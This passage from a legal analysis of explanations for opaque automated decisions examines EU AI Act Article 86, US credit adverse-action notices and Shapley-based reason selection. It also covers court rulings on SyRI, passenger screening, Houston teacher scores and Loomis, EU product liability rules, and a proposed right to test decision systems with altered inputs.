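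It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies. *Article 86*, the online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, however, the EU published the AI Omnibus, a law that postpones much of the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Omnibus delays sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, the systems Article 86 concerns. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not directly cover it.

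The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, but the rules that determine this have been postponed. Those rules also exempt some of the systems listed in Annex III. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to the annex and that the annex can be read without the postponed rules. A company could reply that no system in the annex is legally high-risk until December 2027. The company's reading seems somewhat stronger, so although Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, it probably has little practical effect before the end of 2027.

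### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice, like the letter in the opening example. The duty applies whether a person, a points table or an opaque model made the decision, so an American applicant does not have to prove that it was automated.

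Shanklin and colleagues report that, under the act's Regulation B and its official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors it scored and may not omit any that was a principal reason. These rules require faithfulness about as clearly as the European Court's ruling does. The lender that gave income as the reason when its model relied on postcode would break them, either by citing a factor the model did not score or by omitting the principal one.

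The rules do not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of employment" even if the reader cannot tell whether the lender wanted a longer or a shorter time. This standard suits one purpose of the notices, deterring discrimination, because Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. It is less suited to the other purpose, helping people correct errors and improve a later application.

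Lenders can also choose how to select the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two example methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each item with an average, but one averages applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark and the other averages all applicants. The points table from the opening example, combined with the invented averages below, shows how much the choice can matter.

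| Item | Applicant's points | Shortfall from the maximum | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Loan payment as a share of income | 12 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| Late payments in the last two years | 25 | 0 | 17 | none |
| Age of oldest credit account | 9 | 11 | 15 | 6 |

If the lender compares the applicant's scores with the maximum, the two main reasons are the loan payment and the time in the job, as in the original letter. If it compares them with the scores of people who just passed, the main reasons are the age of the oldest account and the time in the job. The lender could defend either letter, and both would match the table. So even when a model is completely intelligible, an accurate list of reasons depends on a comparison that the applicant never sees.

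In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible, said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on this in May 2025, along with much other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the act and the official interpretation did not change, so a lender still cannot excuse an inaccurate notice by saying that its model is too complex to explain.

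A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if the lender had not intended them. The regulation still bans treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The accuracy of notices may therefore matter more, because a truthful reason can reveal such treatment when a false one might hide it. State laws such as Colorado's SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027, may also fill some of the gap.

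### What a truthful notice would need

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to write these notices for opaque models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues analyse the procedure, which first groups related inputs into factors that can be named in a notice, such as credit history. It then compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses a form of Shapley value to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

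A small invented model shows what can go wrong. It starts each applicant at zero and adds risk points, and the bank refuses anyone with more than 1.5. A recent late payment or a very new credit account adds 2 points, and having both still adds only 2. A short time in the current job adds 1.2. An applicant with all three problems has 3.2 points. The reference profile has none of them and scores zero.

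| Factor | Share of the 3.2 points |
|---|---|
| Short time in current job | 1.2 |
| Recent late payment | 1.0 |
| Very new credit account | 1.0 |

If the notice is limited to two reasons, it will list the short time in the job and either the late payment or the new account. Suppose it lists the late payment. The applicant stays in the job and reapplies once the late payment no longer counts, but the model still treats the account as very new. The new account alone adds 2 points, so the bank refuses again. If the applicant had waited until neither the late payment nor the new account counted, only 1.2 points would have remained and the bank would have approved the application, even with the short time in the job.

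Now suppose the bank picks a different reference profile, someone who also has a short time in the job but is otherwise sound. That person has 1.2 points, so the bank would approve them too. Time in the job no longer contributes to the difference between the applicant and the profile, so the notice lists the late payment and the new account, the two things the applicant needs to change. The model, the applicant and the method are the same in both cases, which differ only in the reference profile that the notice does not mention.

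The model did score both factors that the first notice names, but the notice may still be unlawful because it omits a factor with as large a share as one it includes. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure amounts to a particular test of faithfulness. A notice does better on this test if the score tends to fall further when the bank replaces more of the named factors with the reference values. They argue that a lender should have to justify its choice of test by the notice's purpose, and that the legal setting supports some parts of such a choice but leaves others open.

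To help someone improve an application, a notice would need to state which factors count only in combination and what sort of approved customer the bank used for comparison, but the official interpretation requires neither. A post-hoc explanation can therefore satisfy American law, provided the factors it names really were the principal ones.

### The charge of regulatory fiction

Górski doubts that explanations of this kind help consumers, even when they are accurate. He argues that developers invented methods such as LIME and SHAP to improve their models, while consumers need knowledge they can act on. A bank that passes on the output of such a method, or just mentions that it used AI, formally complies with the law but leaves the borrower no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

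His evidence comes mostly from lawyers. In studies he took part in, the methods marked the passages of a text that had most influenced an AI's classification. Lawyers, who are used to facts and chains of argument, did not know how to interpret the markings. Tax lawyers likewise found the explanations unlike anything they normally worked with. This supports his complaint about raw output, though borrowers reading about their own income and debts are in a different position. The European Court's refusal to accept a bare algorithm is also consistent with his complaint.

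Górski proposes reading the right to explanation broadly, so that it includes a justification. A bank would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that the borrower and the supervisory authorities could examine. He compares the bank to a judge who consults an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they may not justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter. Similarly, he argues, a bank should not justify a decision merely by citing a score. He finds support in the directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

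A bank that had to argue for its decisions in this way would find it harder to use a rule nobody can defend, such as a penalty for a gap in salary payments after parental leave. But Górski's proposal goes too far in accepting that the model's inner workings may stay hidden. A borrower refused because of their postcode could receive a well-argued letter about debt and act on it without improving their chances. Such a letter would be as fictional as a page of SHAP values, and harder to recognise as fiction.

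He suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. The rules could check a letter against the law and the borrower's file, but they could check whether it gave the real grounds for the decision only if somebody knew those grounds.

Górski also dismisses formulas and numerical weights as useless to consumers. This is true of Lucie's 150,000 connections but not of the points table in John-Mathews's experiment. An explanation seems to be useless less because it is technical than because it lacks a rule that people can apply to themselves.

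The European data protection guidelines that Górski quotes to support his view in fact call for both kinds of information. An organisation should say which categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, and also how it builds a person's profile and uses it in the decision. A lender with an opaque model can defend its choice of data, but it can offer the applicant only post-hoc explanations of how the model used the data.

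## Legal limits on deciding with opaque systems

Credit law lets a lender use an opaque model if it can explain the results accurately enough. Courts that review public bodies have sometimes gone further and asked whether an authority may use such a system at all. They start from public bodies' duty to give reasons. A reviewing court usually checks whether the authority used lawful criteria, had its facts right and considered everything relevant, rather than making the decision afresh. It needs the authority's reasons to make these checks.

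Suppose a welfare office stops a man's benefit because it suspects hidden income. If its reason is that he registered several cars within a few months, a court can ask whether he did and whether this is good evidence. If the office can say only that a model gave him a high score, the court has no criterion to review. The Advisory Division of the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, has warned that officials who use a self-learning system do not know why it links one thing to another, so an authority that relies even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. The Hague District Court (2020) quoted this advice in its ruling on SyRI, a fraud detection system.

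### French decisions by algorithm alone

In 2018 France changed its data protection law so that public authorities could take more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike the change down. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so the authority would not know which rules it had applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the change because of the conditions attached to it.

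An authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, describe its main features. If describing them would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not decide by that algorithm alone. People can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. They can also go to court, where the judge may demand to know the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

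The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm processed their case. A parliamentary amendment added these words to the bill (Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL237*). The Council inferred that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

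That ban covers systems that keep learning while officials use them, such as Matthias's adaptive lift. It does not cover a neural network that stops learning before its first decision, but the duty to explain still applies to such a network. An office could give a refused applicant the SHAP values for each input, but these would not describe how the network processed the case. A strict judge would probably reject them, while a lenient one might accept them if the office could show they were accurate. The strictest conditions apply only when an algorithm decides alone, so an authority can avoid them by giving an official the final say.

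The Council accepted less detail in a later case about university admissions, where people take the final decisions. A students' union had challenged a rule that kept universities' selection algorithms confidential. The Council upheld the rule with one reservation, that universities must publish their criteria after the admissions round and say how far they used algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020).

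### Screening air passengers

An EU directive of 2016 requires member states to screen the booking data of air passengers for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A unit in each country compares the data with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria". Automated screening wrongly flags many people, so staff must review each match before they pass it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

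In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The court also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, staff review may become pointless. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially the chance to show that the results were discriminatory.

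The review depends on knowing the reason for the match. Suppose one criterion flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure. An officer who knows that this criterion triggered the match can check the booking and may learn that the passenger is flying to a funeral, but without an explanation the officer does not know which fact to check.

The judges allowed states to withhold the criteria from passengers during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. If they sue, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passengers must be able to examine these too, except where state security is at risk.

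A state could argue that the ban does not cover a network that stops learning before anyone uses it, since such a network cannot change its own criteria. The wording supports this, but the argument from opacity applies just as strongly to a fixed network, because a judge who has to examine the criteria can learn little from several million weights. The wider reading, in which the ban covers fixed networks too, therefore seems more convincing, although the Court did not have to decide the point. Górski also cites the case to support the general claim that people lose their right to a remedy when nobody can trace the reasoning behind a decision.

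### SyRI and the "simple decision tree"

SyRI linked government files on Dutch residents to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could draw on 17 categories of data. If it flagged someone and an analyst confirmed the flag, the labour inspectorate filed a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years without the person's knowledge. The State used SyRI only in districts it regarded as problem areas.

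The State said that SyRI did not learn and only compared data using a "simple decision tree". By its account, the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged anyone who reached a cut-off. The first lender's points table works much the same way, so SyRI may well have been intelligible to the people who ran it. But the State refused to disclose the indicators because it feared that citizens would adapt their behaviour, and The Hague District Court said it could not assess whether the State's description was correct.

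The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link files, but the State had to show that the intrusion was proportionate, and the legislation was too opaque for anyone to verify this. Residents could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and outsiders could not check whether the model linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not solve the problem, because the State also kept secret how they made the final selection. The court also objected to the amount of data and to the lack of any independent review before a project began. The State did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

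The ruling is narrower than is commonly thought. The court did not forbid risk profiles or order the State to give the claimants the model. It found that the legislation did not provide insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate. An independent body with full access to a secret model might therefore be enough. Such a body could read a decision tree but could only test a neural network, and the court did not say whether testing would be enough.

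### Houston's teachers and the right to check a score

The Houston school district in Texas also relied on a secret score, but for dismissals instead of investigations. It rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept the method secret even from the district. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014 (Education Week, 2017).

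The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a lower category. The district never checked the company's scores, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, failed to do so. If the district found an error in one score, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

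In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their samples. An appeal court held that learning how the laboratory generally worked was not enough, because the controllers needed to test the samples themselves. The Texas judge concluded that teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check their scores, so dismissals based on those scores likely breached due process. The district did not have to reveal the company's trade secrets, but it could not base such decisions on secret scores.

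In this ruling, the judge only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial. The parties settled in October 2017, before any final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The judge also rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, since the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He called a score accurate only in the sense that the company had calculated it correctly by its own method. The district could meet this standard with an opaque model. If it gave an expert the model and all the data, the expert could reproduce each score exactly without knowing why one teacher scored lower than another. A chart of SHAP values would not meet the standard, because the teacher could not check the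 chart either. Houston's teachers won a chance to verify their scores, which can help them find a typing error or a fault in the code but helps much less against a bad rule.

### The secret score in Loomis

Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in a criminal case. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged him over a drive-by shooting, and he admitted fleeing an officer and did not contest a charge involving a stolen car, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). His sentencing report included high risk scores from COMPAS. The judge mentioned the scores among other factors and refused probation. Loomis's lawyer argued that nobody could challenge the tool's scientific validity while its owner kept the method secret (Rosenberg, 2016). According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Wisconsin had not yet finished its own study of whether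 COMPAS worked on people in the state.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records used for his COMPAS score, even though he could not see how COMPAS weighed them. It also reasoned that the score had not determined the sentence, because the sentencing judge had given independent reasons. Under the ruling, judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide how severe a sentence should be, and the report containing the score must carry warnings about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

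Houston's lawyers also said that the score was only one factor. The Texas judge did not believe them, because the district's own policy aimed to remove teachers with low scores. Both courts cared how much the score mattered, so they disagreed less about the law than it may seem. But in Wisconsin the only evidence was the sentencing judge's own account, and the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt such accounts. A warning that a score has limits does not explain how a judge should adjust for them in a particular case.

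Checking the inputs could have revealed a wrong entry in Loomis's record, but not a fault in the software or weight given to an irrelevant factor.

### Proving what went wrong

Someone who sues over an opaque decision normally has the burden of proof. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to choose which pneumonia patients to admit, and it sends home a patient with asthma, who dies. In a claim based on fault, the family has to show that the developer or the hospital was careless, for instance by never testing the network on patients with asthma. They also have to show that with a sound model the hospital would have admitted the patient, and that treatment would probably have worked. If the model were additive, an expert could read its asthma term, but with a neural network the family needs access to the system and someone who thinks to check how it handles asthma.

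Discrimination is also hard to prove because the evidence usually comes from comparing many cases, as with the paired loan applications. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a US case in which a company's hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55. The regulator could show this from the software's results across many applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed a man who blamed the software firm Workday for repeated rejections to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

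Courts can also shift the burden of proof to the party that uses an opaque system. In the Danfoss case of 1989, women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, but nobody could tell from the pay system why any employee earned what they did. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The women still had to show the difference in average pay, and a single job applicant rarely has such statistics.

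### The new rules on product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) shifts some of this burden for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under both, injured people must prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. The maker of an adaptive lift that injured someone therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that the lift had changed its own settings.

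Claimants who present enough facts to make their case plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Claimants can also benefit from presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut:

| The court presumes | if |
|---|---|
| a defect | the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
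| that the defect caused the harm | the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| a defect, a causal link or both | technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

The last presumption matters most for opaque models. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that they face excessive difficulty. In the asthma case, the family might show that the network repeatedly sent home patients whom doctors would have admitted. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the network was sound, which is difficult if its own engineers do not understand how it works. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a financial reason to prefer models they can defend, though it does not ban opaque products.

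The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or job. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have come closer to covering such refusals. In claims based on fault, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Refused applicants therefore still depend on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

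### Evidentiary rights in place of explanations

Stewart argues that people who want to challenge a decision need evidence more than explanations. Someone told that their debts are too high doesn't know whether the lender calculated the figure correctly, or whether correcting it would change the result. Stewart proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, people would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, where they could try up to 50 variations of their case. The organisation would have to run these tests on the same version of the model that made the decision.

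In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, aged 58, with a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference or reconsider. If the employer instead gave her a counterfactual explanation, it would choose which change to mention, and it would be very unlikely to choose this one.

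The proposal rests partly on a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended.

| Claimants' access to evidence | Won or settled | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10 |

All six claims that failed despite full access to the evidence were against online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post. Good explanations made no visible difference to the outcomes. Claimants with access to evidence won about as often whether or not they had received a good explanation, and the four who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

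Stewart accepts that the survey does not show that access causes success. Lawyers take on cases they think they can prove, and judges may order disclosure in cases that already look strong. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which makes the problem worse because claimants who can do that already have a better case. One person classified all the disputes, and two of the tables give slightly different numbers of losing claimants. The survey is better evidence that people without access rarely win than that giving them access would help.

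The right to test would still be useful. The applicant whose parental leave had lowered a credit score could check for this without waiting for the lender to suspect it. Stewart also proposes standard tests for protected characteristics, which would take 10 to 15 of the 50 attempts, so people would not have to think of every test themselves. But an altered case can be unrealistic. If Maria's CV lists jobs from the 1990s, changing her graduation year to 2011 makes the CV inconsistent, and the model may be reacting to the inconsistency. An organisation could also make its system behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits to detect this.

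### Whether a good explanation tool would be enough

Most of these rules leave room for an opaque model, but few of them would accept an explanation tool as a substitute for intelligibility.

| Rule or case | What it requires | Opaque model with a good explanation tool |
|---|---|---|
| French Constitutional Council | A detailed, intelligible account of how the algorithm processed the person's case | Perhaps, if the model is fixed and the account is accurate |
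| EU passenger screening | Criteria that people set in advance and that staff and courts can examine | Probably not |
| SyRI | Insight into the model, or safeguards that make up for its absence | Perhaps, with independent checks |
| Houston | A way to verify the score | Only if teachers can also rerun the model |
| Loomis | Warnings, and independent reasons for the sentence | Yes, and even without the tool |
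| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence, with presumptions for the claimant | Yes, but the maker may have to prove that the product was sound |

The passenger case comes closest to requiring intelligibility, and it is the only one of the five court cases in which the judges discussed the opacity of machine learning itself at length. The systems in The Hague, Houston and Wisconsin were secret, and at least two may have been fairly simple, so disclosure could have solved much of the problem. Lawyers who cite those cases against neural networks are extending them, though often reasonably, because a resident is equally unable to contest a model's result whether the model is secret or too complex to follow.

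An explanation tool would have to meet a high standard in court. The authority is defending its own decision, so it has the same reason as a bank to choose the mildest explanation. If the tool identifies the wrong factor, the officer who reviews a flagged passenger will check the wrong fact, and the judge will review a criterion the system never applied. Direct tests by a court-appointed expert would be better evidence, but they would still show only how the model responded to the cases the expert tried.

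Górski suggests a way around the problem by distinguishing how someone arrives at a conclusion from how they defend it. Scientists may get an idea from a dream, as long as their evidence supports it. An authority could likewise use an opaque model only to choose whom to investigate, then base its decision on what the investigation finds. If an inspector visits a flagged resident and discovers undeclared income, that income is the actual ground for stopping the benefit, and a court can review it without knowing anything about the model.

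But an authority also needs to justify its choice of whom to investigate. The Hague court treated a risk report as a serious intrusion even though it led to no automatic penalty. If an authority uses a model that directs inspectors mainly to immigrant neighbourhoods, the inspectors may be right to stop every benefit they stop, while people elsewhere with the same undeclared income keep theirs. The inspectors' findings cannot justify that difference. The authority would have to defend the rule that selected the residents, which it may not know if the model is opaque.
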